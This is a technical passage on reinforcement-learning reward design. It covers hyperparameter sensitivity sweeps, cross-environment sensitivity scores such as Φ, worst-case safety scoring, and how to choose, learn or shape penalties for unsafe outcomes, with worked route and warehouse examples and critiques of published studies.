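The plot should also show the uncertainty at each point. A confidence interval shows how precisely the designer knows the average, and it shrinks as runs accumulate. With three seeds, a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, compared with 0.7 for ten seeds. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains a stated share of agents, such as 90 per cent, and it doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose 19 of 20 agents trained at some penalty take the safe route and the other takes the risky one. Their average fall rate is 1.45 per cent, which meets the 2 per cent limit, but the agent on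 the risky route falls on 10 per cent of its trips. For safety metrics, the designer should therefore plot tolerance intervals or every individual run.

Patterson and colleagues illustrate three shapes of curve. The good one is a smooth bowl (upside down if higher scores are better), where performance gets gradually worse on both sides of the best value. The second is a sharp V, where performance is good at only one point. The algorithm may be that sensitive, or the tested values may be too far apart, and the only way to tell is to test more values near the best one. In the third, the best score is at the edge of the tested range, so the true best value may lie outside it.

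A curve that stays nearly flat over a wide range suggests insensitivity, provided the scores are good. Patterson and colleagues note that insensitivity is hard to show convincingly because it requires testing a wide range, many intermediate values and possibly several environments (how to combine scores across environments is a separate problem).

The last step is to report the working range as the ratio of its ends, so that hyperparameters with different units can be compared. A value belongs in the range only if the unfavourable end of its confidence interval is still acceptable. For the route example, the report should state that penalties from 32 to 256 worked, a ratio of 8, and that 16 and 512 failed. It should also give the default value, which may be close to the edge of the range. A penalty of 25, for example, is within the true working range but only 7 per cent above the point where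 the agent switches to the risky route.

### Sweeping several hyperparameters

Most rewards have more than one hyperparameter. With four hyperparameters and five values for each, the designer can vary one at a time, try all 625 combinations, or sample combinations at random.

| Design | Combinations | Runs with 10 seeds each | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 17 | 170 | Failures that occur only when two or more values change |
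| Full grid | 625 | 6,250 | Anything between the five chosen values |
| Random sample of 60 | 60 | 600 | Small regions of good or bad settings, and the shape of each separate curve |

The one-at-a-time design needs 17 combinations (1 + 4 × 4) because its sweeps share the default. The full grid needs 625 (5⁴). If each combination is run ten times and each run takes 12 hours, the shortest training time for the simulated arm, the one-at-a-time design would take one machine 85 days and the full grid more than eight years.

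The route example shows how a one-at-a-time sweep can miss an interaction between two reward settings. From a baseline fall penalty of 50 and goal reward of 10, raising the penalty to 400 gives a safe agent, and so does lowering the goal reward to 6. But the sweep never tests both changes together, which would lower the safe route's expected return to about −3 and leave the agent at the start.

Random sampling does test such combinations, and it can try a new value of every hyperparameter in each run instead of only five. Sixty random settings have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from a region that fills 5 per cent of the space, but only a 45 per cent chance if the region fills 1 per cent. The chosen ranges also affect the result. Patterson and colleagues point out that an unreasonably wide range can make an algorithm look sensitive when its useful settings are easy to find.

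They also describe a compromise, sweeping one hyperparameter over fixed values while drawing the others at random for each run. Testing five penalty values, each with 30 random settings of the other three constants, would take 150 runs. The resulting penalty curve doesn't depend on one set of defaults, but varying the other constants makes each point noisier. For a safety penalty, a sensible plan is to start with a one-at-a-time sweep and then test combinations of values near the ends of each constant's working range, where a joint failure is most likely.

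### A published sweep: AgentOPSD

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, trained language models on tasks that take many turns, such as finding and moving objects in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. AgentOPSD estimates how much each turn changed the chance of success and multiplies that turn's advantage by

(1 − λ) + λ·w

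where w lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Here λ controls how strongly the method redistributes credit, and λ = 0 gives ordinary GRPO. It is strictly a learning hyperparameter, since it leaves the task's reward alone, but a sweep of a reward weight can go wrong in the same ways.

| λ | Largest change to an advantage | ALFWorld success, 7-billion-parameter model | Search-QA accuracy, 3-billion-parameter model |
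|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 89.1% | 46.7% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 84.4% | 45.1% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 83.6% | 45.4% |

The best value, 0.5, is the highest one tested. λ can go up to 1, so performance might keep rising above 0.5. Runs at 0.75 and 1 would show whether it does. The sweep gives some support for 0.5 over the smaller values, because 0.5 performed best on both tasks. But if λ had no effect, the same value would still come first on both tasks a quarter of the time.

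The smaller differences are harder to interpret. The paper doesn't state how many seeds it used, and the shaded bands on its sensitivity plots show local variation around a rolling average, not variation between training runs. If the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points, detecting the 4.7-point gap between 0.5 and 0.25 would take about 18 seeds per value, and detecting the 1.5-point gap between 0.25 and 0.1 would take about 175. With a standard deviation of half a point, two or three seeds per value might be enough for both. The number of test episodes matters too. The four ALFWorld scores match 114, 108, 110 and 107 successes out of 128. If there were 128 episodes, the gap between 0.25 and 0.1 is a difference of two successful episodes.

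The comparison with GRPO also suggests a lot of noise. At λ = 0.01, no advantage changes by more than 0.2 per cent, so the result should be close to GRPO's. But GRPO scored 2.4 points lower on ALFWorld (81.2 per cent) and 9 points lower on Search-QA (36.4 per cent). Such a small change is unlikely to explain either gap. Variation between runs, or another difference between the baseline and the sweep, is a more likely cause.

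Wang and colleagues also varied a decay factor that controls how quickly the method discounts evidence from earlier turns. ALFWorld scores ranged from 82.0 to 89.1 per cent, and they describe the method as not particularly sensitive to this factor. Yet this 7.1-point spread is larger than the 5.5 points for λ, which they describe as having the clearest effect. Neither description is well supported without a measure of the variation between seeds. Setting a threshold for acceptable performance in advance would also have helped. If the threshold is 80 per cent success, every tested λ passes, giving a working range of at least 50-fold, but ordinary GRPO passes too. If it is 88 per cent, only λ = 0.5 passes.

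### The flat but poor curve

An older study shows how a measure of sensitivity can reward an algorithm for failing consistently. Steckelmacher, Plisnier and colleagues (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics*, introduced an algorithm called BDPI and compared its sensitivity to learning hyperparameters with that of several algorithms then in common use. For each algorithm, they sampled more than 2,000 configurations at random and recorded the total reward over 800 episodes of a simulated lunar landing. They then took 4 million random pairs of configurations and calculated

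sensitivity = sum of (weight × difference in score) ÷ sum of weights

The measure weights the absolute score difference between each pair of configurations by 1 divided by the distance between them, so pairs with similar settings count for more. A low result means that changing the settings has little effect on the score.

| Algorithm | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| DQN with prioritised replay | 930 |
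| BDPI | 1,167 |
| DQN | 1,326 |
| A2C | 2,369 |
| PPO | 2,452 |
| ACKTR | 5,815 |

By this measure, a version of DQN was the most robust algorithm. But when Steckelmacher and colleagues plotted the scores, they found that the DQN algorithms had done about equally badly at every configuration. BDPI was slightly more sensitive than the best DQN version, but 35 per cent of its configurations beat every other algorithm's best configuration.

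These rankings are not a guide to how the algorithms compare today, because the comparison used one task and a short training budget, and BDPI's own designers chose the ranges. They also restricted every algorithm to a single copy of the environment, although PPO and ACKTR often train on many copies at once. As printed, the formula measures distance in raw units, so a change of thousands in the size of a memory buffer would outweigh any change in a learning rate of 0.0001 unless the experimenter rescales the settings first.

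The same mistake is easy to make with a safety penalty. A warehouse robot that stays parked at every penalty tested would get a perfect result from this formula. Sorting the configurations by score, as Steckelmacher and colleagues did, exposes the problem by showing both how good the scores are and how much they vary. Adding scores for a random agent and an agent that does nothing gives the reader baselines for comparison.

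## How to score sensitivity across several environments

A sweep in one environment shows how hard a hyperparameter is to set there. A company with many warehouses also wants to know whether one penalty will work in all of them. Suppose a second building has the same two routes as the route example, but a fall is a tenth as likely on each. The safe route is then optimal for penalties between 323 and 4,990, compared with 23.3 to 490 in the first building. In each building, the highest penalty that works is at least 15 times the lowest, but only penalties between 323 and 490 work in both.

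In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White measure how much performance an algorithm loses when it has to use the same hyperparameters in every environment. They designed the method for the learning algorithm's hyperparameters, but it needs only a few changes to work for those of the reward.

### The sensitivity formula

The method first puts all environments on a common scale, because returns can differ enormously. At its best settings, PPO averaged a return of about 2,312 in Halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, and about 33 in Swimmer. Without rescaling, a 2 per cent change in Halfcheetah would outweigh everything that happened in Swimmer. The normalised score is

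S(e, h) = (m(e, h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

Here e is an environment, h is a setting (one value for every hyperparameter in the sweep), and m(e, h) is the performance of h in e, averaged over seeds. In the paper, performance is the average return during training. p₅(e) and p₉₅(e) are the 5th and 95th percentiles of performance in e across all the algorithms and settings in the study. A poor setting therefore scores about 0 and a very good one about 1, though extreme results can fall outside that range.

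The sensitivity of an algorithm, Φ, is then

Φ = (1/N) Σₑ maxₕ S(e, h) − maxₕ (1/N) Σₑ S(e, h)

where N is the number of environments, Σₑ adds up the scores over environments, and maxₕ picks the setting with the highest value. The first term is the average score when each environment has its own best setting. The second is the average score of the best single setting.

For example, suppose an experimenter tests three settings in two environments:

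| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.575 |
| Best in each environment | 0.9 (A) | 0.95 (C) | 0.925 |

The best single setting is B, so the sensitivity is 0.925 − 0.70 = 0.225. B loses the least overall, although it is not the best setting in either environment.

Φ is never negative, and it is zero when one setting is the best in every environment. It does not measure how wide the range of working settings is. An algorithm that works at only one setting out of 625 has a sensitivity of zero if that setting is the best in every environment, and the designer can publish it as the default. An algorithm can also have a wide working range in each environment and still be sensitive across them. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann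 and colleagues, 2024) found that DQN tolerated a range of learning rates in each of two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Puddle World, but that very few learning rates were good in both.

### Plotting performance against sensitivity

An algorithm that fails equally at every setting also has a sensitivity of zero, so Adkins and colleagues plot sensitivity (Φ) on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. They measure performance as the score when each environment gets its own best setting (the tuned score). They place a reference algorithm at the centre and draw a line with a slope of 1 through it.

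The tuned score minus Φ is the score of the best single setting, so all points on the diagonal share that score. An algorithm above the diagonal beats the reference when each must use a single setting across all environments.

| Change from the reference algorithm | Result when tuned per environment | Result with one setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned score rises, sensitivity falls | Better | Better |
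| Both rise, tuned score by more | Better | Better |
| Both fall, sensitivity by more | Worse | Better |
| Both rise, sensitivity by more | Better | Worse |
| Tuned score falls, sensitivity rises | Worse | Worse |

### What normalisation did to PPO

Many implementations of PPO normalise some of the quantities the algorithm learns from, rescaling them to a standard range. Developers often say this makes PPO easier to tune. Adkins and colleagues tested this by comparing plain PPO with six variants. Three normalised the advantages, two normalised the agent's observations, and one compressed the values that the critic learns to predict.

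The study varied four learning hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and the critic, the weight of the entropy bonus, and a parameter that mixes short-term and long-term estimates of the return. Five values of each gave 625 settings. Every setting was run 200 times in each of five simulated robot environments from the Brax suite. The whole study took over 4.3 million runs.

All three forms of advantage normalisation raised both the tuned score and sensitivity. The most common form, which standardises the advantages within each small batch of data, raised the tuned score by more than it raised sensitivity. The other two, which divide the advantages by a running estimate of the spread of returns, raised sensitivity by more than the tuned score. Those two therefore rank above plain PPO when every algorithm is tuned separately in each environment, but below it, going by the point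 estimates, when one setting has to be used everywhere.

No variant clearly improved both the tuned score and sensitivity. Normalising observations may have lowered sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to be sure. Compressing the critic's targets lowered the tuned score and may have raised sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues note that the five environments may not have differed enough in reward size for compression to help.

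The pattern mostly held when any one of the five environments was dropped. But the scores are less informative about reliability because the study excluded settings at which an algorithm diverged in more than 10 per cent of runs and, for the remaining settings, averaged only the runs that did not diverge. A safety test should count diverging runs as failures.

### How many hyperparameters need tuning

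Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a single hyperparameter adjusted for each environment and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore also calculate an effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the smallest number of hyperparameters that must vary between environments to reach 95 per cent of the tuned score. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the best single setting and use it in every environment.
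2. Choose a group of hyperparameters, give them the best values for each environment, and leave the others at their shared values.
3. Repeat this for every possible group, and find the smallest one that reaches 95 per cent of the tuned score.

In the three-setting example, the target would be 0.95 × 0.925, or about 0.88. Suppose each setting consists of a fall penalty and a goal reward. If tuning the penalty alone raises the average from 0.70 to 0.89, the effective dimensionality is 1. If tuning either hyperparameter alone can't raise the average above 0.85, the effective dimensionality is 2. The 95 per cent threshold is a convention that the designer can change.

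In the PPO experiment, some variants gained almost nothing from tuning more than three hyperparameters, while others kept improving with each one. The best three to tune included the entropy bonus weight for plain PPO, but were the two learning rates and the mixing parameter for the two variants that divide advantages by the spread of returns. This fits the claim that scaling advantages makes the entropy weight easier to set, although those two variants were more sensitive overall.

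The effective dimensionality across several environments can be larger than the number of hyperparameters that matter in any one of them. If the fall penalty matters in one building and a distance threshold matters in another, each building needs one adjustment, but the effective dimensionality across both is two. This seems to be common with the learning algorithm's hyperparameters. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) found that one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the effect in each environment, but not always the same ones. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on one task and the clipping range on another.

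*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports a similar result across 57 continuous-control environments. The top three hyperparameters accounted for 54 to 78 per cent of the total association with performance, depending on the algorithm, but the most important ones often changed between environments. On 54 Atari games, however, the learning rate ranked first for every algorithm. The study measures association by rank correlation, which works poorly when performance is bad at both ends of a hyperparameter's range. A penalty that works only at middle values could have a correlation near zero and still determine whether the agent works.

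### Difference, ratio and transfer

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, used Φ in about 27,000 training runs and criticised it for favouring weak algorithms. Halving every score in the three-setting example also halves Φ, to 0.1125, although the algorithm is now worse and no easier to tune. They therefore divide Φ by the tuned score, which gives 24 per cent both before and after the halving. On seven continuous-control tasks, this relative sensitivity was 37.9 per cent for PPO, 17.5 per cent for soft actor-critic and 13.8 per cent for their best variant, which trains the critic on longer stretches of stored experience.

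A ratio of scores is useful only if a score of zero has a fixed meaning, such as no parcels delivered. If zero is the 5th percentile of scores across whichever settings the experimenter tested, adding a few very bad settings can change the ratio even though the agents of interest perform the same as before.

A low relative sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that a good setting is easy to find. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) tested optimisers, the algorithms that update a neural network's weights, on nine tasks outside reinforcement learning. The best single setting kept 65.5 per cent of the tuned score for the optimiser NAdamW and 61.4 per cent for DiLoCo. This share is 1 minus the relative sensitivity, so NAdamW's was lower. But 70 per cent of NAdamW's settings failed by the study's threshold, compared with 1 per cent of DiLoCo's, so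 DiLoCo was the better choice with five or fewer tuning attempts.

Computing Φ also requires testing the shared setting in every environment, which is impossible for a building that has not opened yet. Kleuker and colleagues therefore add a transfer score. They choose the best setting on all environments but one, score it on the one left out, and repeat for each environment. In the three-setting example, tuning only in the first environment selects A, which scores 0.3 in the second, and tuning only in the second selects C, which scores 0.2 in the first. The transfer score is the average of the two, 0.25, far below B's 0.70. Two environments are an extreme case, but the loss was also large in their continuous-control experiments, where PPO lost more than half of its tuned score on the task left out and their best variant lost about a quarter.

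### Environments, grid and normalisation

Sensitivity scores are comparable only when they come from the same environments. Adding two easy environments where all three settings score equally would halve the sensitivity in the example, from 0.225 to 0.1125. Normalisation partly prevents this, because it stretches small differences in an easy environment to fill the whole scale. A small selection of environments can also give misleading results. In their benchmark study, Patterson and colleagues repeatedly chose hyperparameters on two of six environments, using three seeds per setting, and then tested four algorithms on all six. Only about 40 per cent of these simulated experiments ranked the algorithms correctly.

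The spacing of the grid can change the result just as much. In the two-building example, let an agent's score be 1 if it takes the safe route and 0 otherwise. In a sweep over powers of 2, penalties from 32 to 256 work in the first building and penalties from 512 to 4,096 work in the second, but none works in both. The sensitivity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding a penalty of 400 to the grid reduces the sensitivity to zero, because 400 works in both buildings.

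A coarse grid can also miss every acceptable setting for an environment. If the safe route has a 6 per cent chance of a fall, it is optimal only for penalties between 65 and 73.3, and no power of 2 lies in that range. The agent then scores 0 in both terms of the formula, so this building adds nothing to the total loss. Before calculating Φ, a designer should check that the grid includes at least one acceptable setting for each environment.

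Normalisation can even change which setting wins. Suppose the scores in the three-setting example come from success rates, with percentiles of 10 and 90 per cent in the first environment and 97 and 99 per cent in the second. The success rates are then:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 97.6% | 89.8% |
| B | 66% | 98.4% | 82.2% |
| C | 26% | 98.9% | 62.5% |

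The best single setting is now A, and tuning each environment separately would gain only 0.65 percentage points. The normalised sensitivity of 0.225 came mostly from counting a 2-point range in the second environment the same as an 80-point range in the first. Adkins and colleagues argue that differences within a narrow range may be just as significant as those within a wide one, which is reasonable when returns have no common unit. With success rates, the designer can usually judge whether the difference between 97.6 and 98.9 per cent matters.

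Noise tends to raise Φ, because the first term uses the best-scoring setting in each environment, and that setting's score is likely to be too high. In the earlier example of five equally good penalties with three seeds each, the best score was about 3.4 points too high. If this happens in each of five environments, the tuned average is also about 3.4 points too high, but the best single setting's average is only about 1.5 points too high. Φ is then about 1.9 points when its true value is zero. Patterson and colleagues likewise found that, with ten or fewer seeds, the bias from tuning per environment was several times larger than the bias from choosing one shared setting. Scoring the chosen settings on fresh seeds removes the inflation.

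### Adapting the score to rewards

For a reward hyperparameter, the main change is to replace the return with the task metric, since the return itself depends on the hyperparameter being tested. The designer should measure the task metric on the finished agent, unless behaviour during training also matters, as it does for a robot that learns among people. Measuring only the finished agent may require more seeds. When Adkins and colleagues used the return at the end of training instead of the average during training, the results were noisy because some agents' performance collapsed late in training.

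The designer can then replace the percentiles with fixed levels. A score of 0 might be the result of an agent that does nothing, and 1 the result the designer needs. These levels stay the same when someone adds another algorithm or a wider range of penalties. Capping scores at 1 also stops very good results in one building from making up for poor results in another.

The choice of metric can decide whether a reward looks sensitive. If the agent must take the safe route, the two buildings share a working range of 323 to 490. The earlier requirement was that the agent reach the goal on at least 85 per cent of trips and fall on at most 2 per cent. Under that requirement, the risky route also qualifies in the second building, because the agent falls on only 1 per cent of trips there. The shared range then widens to 23.3 to 490, and a sweep over powers of 2 gives a sensitivity of zero instead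 of 0.5.

As in a single sweep, the learning hyperparameters should be treated the same way at every penalty. Otherwise Φ mixes their effect with the penalty's, and a building may appear to need its own penalty when it really needs a different learning rate.

### A worst-case score for safety

An average can hide a building where the agent is unsafe. Suppose one penalty scores 0.99 on a safety metric in nine buildings and 0.10 in the tenth, while another scores 0.88 in all ten. The first has the higher average (0.901), so it counts as the best single setting under Φ. The sensitivity is only 0.078, even though the agent is unsafe in the tenth building.

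In an appendix to their benchmark study, Patterson and colleagues instead choose the setting with the best result in its worst environment:

worst-case score = maxₕ minₑ S(e, h)

where minₑ takes the lowest score across environments. This gives 0.88 in the ten-building example and selects the second penalty. To see what sharing a penalty costs, the designer can compare this with minₑ maxₕ S(e, h), the lowest score when each building has its own best penalty. That is also 0.88 here, so sharing costs nothing by this measure. In the three-setting example, the two values are 0.70 and 0.90, and sharing costs 0.20.

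The worst-case score should cover the task metric as well as the safety metric, because an agent that never moves may be safe in every building. One way is to score each agent on both metrics and keep the lower score.

Averaging over seeds can hide failures in the same way. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on Cartpole 250 times with one fixed setting, about 70 per cent of runs had returns of around 20 and the rest around 250. Almost none of these agents had a return near the mean of roughly 90. In a comparison of four learning rates on the same task, the one with the best average was not the one that best avoided very poor runs. For a safety metric, S(e, h) should therefore use the share of training runs that meet the required level, or a low percentile of the runs' scores, instead of the mean.

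The worst-case score reflects only one environment at a time. Cartpole was DQN's worst environment at many settings, so the choice of setting probably depended mostly on cartpole and little on performance in a simulated lunar landing. Improving an agent everywhere except in its worst environment would leave the score unchanged. Reporting every environment's score at the chosen setting makes such improvements visible and shows which building limits the choice of penalty.

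## Choosing a fixed penalty for unsafe outcomes

If a fixed penalty is too small, the optimal policy is unsafe, and further training only makes the agent better at following it. If the penalty is too large, the agent may refuse the task, or training may become too noisy to find the safe policy. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) states that penalty factors in safe reinforcement learning need careful tuning and often have to be large, and that badly tuned ones produce either over-cautious policies or persistent violations.

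### Why a heavy penalty slows learning

In the route example, the safe route is optimal for every penalty P between 23.3 and 490, but learning to take it is much harder near the top of the range. A trip on the safe route returns 5 if the agent stays upright and −5 − P if it falls, which happens once in 100 trips. As P rises, the average return falls towards zero, which is the return for refusing, and the spread of returns grows.

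| Penalty P | Mean return | Standard deviation | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.65 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10.9 | 32 |
| 200 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 208 |
| 400 | 0.9 | 40.8 | 8,200 |

The last column gives the number of trips after which the mean is two standard errors above zero, which is 4 × (standard deviation ÷ mean)². This formula is rough for small numbers of trips. The penalties in the first and last rows have the same optimal policy, but the numbers of trips differ by a factor of about 3,700.

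At P = 400, the average return over a batch of trips is negative whenever more than 1 trip in 82 ends in a fall. The true rate is 1 in 100, but a batch can exceed the threshold by chance, which makes the safe route look worse than refusing. The probability of this is 26 per cent with 100 trips and 21 per cent with 1,000. An algorithm that updates on such a batch moves the agent towards refusing.

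A beginner also falls more often than a trained agent. If an agent still falls on 5 per cent of its safe-route trips, refusing is better at any penalty above 90. At P = 200 the algorithm may therefore teach the agent to refuse before it has practised enough to bring its fall rate down to 1 per cent. This is how the cars that Knox and colleagues describe get stuck at not moving. The upper switching value of 490 applies only to an agent that has already reached the 1 per cent rate.

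Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards, as GRPO does, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a group of four trips consists of a refusal (return 0), a success on the safe route (5), a success on the risky route (8) and a fall on the safe route. At P = 25, the safe success has an advantage 0.33 higher than the refusal. At P = 400, the fall makes the standard deviation so large that the difference is only 0.03. The agent then learns very little about whether to set out, though it still learns that falling is bad.

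Robots that handle objects may be especially prone to this. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) describes high penalties as common in robotics, and its test tasks include pushing and flipping a cube. A robot must touch the cube to make any progress, and its first touches are clumsy. If the reward penalises collisions heavily, keeping the arm away from the cube may be the best behaviour that random exploration finds. The paper's method explores whole movements before training a policy that reacts step by step, because small random changes to single actions seldom lead to a new way of making contact.

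### ROSARL's bound on the smallest safe penalty

These drawbacks are a reason to look for the smallest penalty that works. With two known policies, that penalty is the switching value between them. Most tasks have too many policies to compare in pairs, so Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that is large enough whatever the policies are.

Their setting is a task without discounting that ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and some terminal states are unsafe. They call a policy safe if no other policy has a lower chance of ending in an unsafe state, wherever the agent starts. The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe in this sense. It replaces the ordinary reward for entering an unsafe state, and they calculate it from two properties of the environment:

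- The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before the episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish.
- The controllability, C, is the smallest difference that a choice between two policies makes to the chance of a safe ending. For each pair of policies, it counts the state where they differ most.

If every ordinary reward lies between R_min and R_max, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

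min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

The second term is a worst-case switching value: the largest possible gain in reward divided by the smallest possible difference in the chance of harm. Over an episode of at most D expected steps, one policy can earn at most D × (R_max − R_min) more than another. If the other policy is safer, its chance of harm is lower by at least C. A penalty of this size therefore outweighs the gain for any such pair of policies.

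The 2023 paper also claims that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, but its own example contradicts this. An agent starts in a state with two actions. The careful action leads towards the goal with probability 1 − p and into the unsafe state with probability p, and the other action reverses these probabilities. On the way to the goal, the agent passes through a waiting state that it leaves with probability 1 − p at each step. Every step gives a reward of −1. For p between 0 and 0.5, reaching the goal through the waiting state takes 1 + 1/(1 − p) steps on average, so the careful action becomes optimal once the penalty exceeds that number. The formula gives a larger value, 2/(1 − 2p).

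| p | Smallest penalty that works | Penalty from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 3.0 | 100 |

The two penalties agree when nothing is random. As p approaches 0.5, the actions differ less in safety, so the formula's penalty grows without limit while the necessary one stays below 3. In a later *ROSARL* poster, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) state a weaker result, that diameter and controllability only bound the Minmax penalty. They also report that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large environment.

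The bound can be too loose to use. In the route example with only the two routes available, D = 10 steps, rewards are between −0.5 and 9.5, and C = 0.09. The formula gives a penalty of about 1,100, although 23.3 is enough. If the agent could also refuse, a penalty of 1,100 would make it refuse.

Refusing would even be the only safe policy in the route example under ROSARL's definition, because every other policy has some chance of a fall. The theory avoids this outcome by assuming that total reward falls without limit if the agent never finishes, so the agent cannot gain by standing still forever. A designer whose robot can end an episode by parking needs a different definition of success, such as a minimum completion rate and a maximum harm rate.

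### Learning the penalty during training

ROSARL's practical algorithm doesn't calculate D or C. It uses the critic, which estimates the expected return from each state, and works as follows:

1. Set the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, and the lowest and highest value estimates, to 0.
2. After each step, update these four records with the new reward and the critic's estimate for the current state.
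3. Set the penalty to the lowest value estimate minus the highest, or to the lowest reward if that is more negative.
4. If the agent has just entered an unsafe state, replace its reward with this penalty.
5. Update the policy and the critic as usual.

The algorithm uses the difference between the value estimates in place of D × (R_min − R_max). It does not divide by C, which is correct only if the environment is deterministic. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that in other environments the penalty will grow anyway, because each accident lowers the critic's estimates.

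In a simplified calculation that ignores every reward except the penalty in the worst state the agent visits, the penalty settles near the highest value estimate divided by 1 − q, where q is the chance of immediate harm in that state. If the highest estimate is 1, the penalty settles at 2 when q is 50 per cent and at 10 when q is 90 per cent. If harm is certain in some state, the penalty keeps growing. The penalty can never fall, because the algorithm keeps the most extreme estimate it has seen, even if that estimate came from a temporary critic error. Anyone using the method should therefore plot the penalty over training and check that it levels off.

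Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algorithm in a grid world with a patch of lava, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. With probability 0.25, a random action replaced the one the agent chose. They compared fixed lava penalties from 0 to 5, averaging over 70 runs. Agents trained with small penalties ended up in the lava, and those trained with large penalties took longer to converge. The learned penalty gave a good balance between avoiding lava and converging quickly, and it was larger when random actions were more frequent.

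They then tested the learned penalty on a simulated robot that drives to a goal among hazards, where any collision ends the episode. The baselines were TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, with a collision reward of −1, and two methods that try to keep costs below a limit, here set to zero. Over 10 seeds, all three baselines earned high returns but collided fairly often. TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less and earned somewhat lower returns. The learned penalty was therefore better than a fixed penalty of 1 on this task. The robot experiment did not include a sweep over fixed penalties, so it doesn't show whether the learned penalty would beat the best one from a sweep.

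The method did worse when its assumptions didn't hold. In the original version of the robot task, a collision doesn't end the episode, so the agent can incur the penalty many times. The learned penalty still reduced collisions, but the agent struggled to earn reward. The method also treats all harms as equally bad, though Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby. They suggest scaling the penalty by severity as future work.

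In a follow-up, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep only the rule. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values, and they stress that it introduces no new hyperparameters. But the designer's choices still affect the penalty indirectly, because it now depends on the critic's estimates, which depend on the learning rate and the scale of the task reward.

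### When a finite penalty reproduces a constraint

Designers often want a constraint, such as never hitting a wall or falling on at most 2 per cent of trips. Whether a finite penalty gives the same policy as the constraint depends on the kind of constraint and the shape of the penalty.

A finite penalty can enforce complete avoidance if avoidance is possible and harm follows an unsafe action within a known time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves this for environments without chance. Its agent gets stuck in an unsafe state once it enters one, and receives −K at every later step. An action counts as unsafe if it makes a violation unavoidable, even if the violation comes later, as when a car is already too fast to stop before a wall. Suppose the violation comes after at most H steps. At best, the unsafe action earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps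 and −K from then on. The safe action earns at least the minimum reward r_min forever. With discount factor γ, the safe action is better whenever

K > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty K must exceed 0.11 if the violation comes within 10 steps, 1.7 if it can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay because of discounting. Any K above the threshold gives an optimal policy that always takes safe actions, so the safety of the optimal policy doesn't depend on the exact value, but a heavy penalty still makes learning difficult.

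A limit above zero is harder to reproduce with a fixed penalty. Suppose the route agent may fall on at most 2 per cent of its trips and can choose its route at random. The best policy within this limit takes the risky route on one trip in nine, which gives a fall rate of exactly 2 per cent. No fixed penalty per fall makes this mixture the only optimal policy. At the switching value of 23.3, every mixture is equally good, and at any other penalty, always taking the same route is best.

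Two other penalties apply only to the part of the fall rate, F, that exceeds the limit. The exact penalty subtracts β × max(0, F − 0.02) from the expected return, and the quadratic penalty subtracts β × max(0, F − 0.02)².

| Penalty | Weight | Fall rate of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty per fall | 20 | 10% |
| Fixed penalty per fall | 30 | 1% |
| Exact | 30 | 2% |
| Exact | 3,000 | 2% |
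| Quadratic | 1,000 | 3.17% |
| Quadratic | 10,000 | 2.12% |
| Quadratic | 100,000 | 2.01% |

Taking the risky route more often raises the return by 23.3 for each unit increase in the fall rate. An exact penalty with any weight above 23.3 outweighs this gain as soon as the agent crosses the limit, so the optimal policy keeps the fall rate at the limit. The quadratic penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so the optimal policy always exceeds the limit slightly, by 11.7/β in this example.

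The quadratic form is still useful because it is smooth, whereas the slope of the exact penalty jumps from 0 to β at the limit. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) uses a quadratic penalty for agents that should visit as many different situations as possible while respecting a constraint. It proves that the final policy comes within any chosen tolerance of the best value and violates the constraint by no more than that tolerance. The proof relies on smoothness. If the limit is strict, the designer can set the target slightly below it to allow for the small violation. In the route example, a target of 1.9 per cent with β = 100,000 gives a fall rate of about 1.91 per cent.

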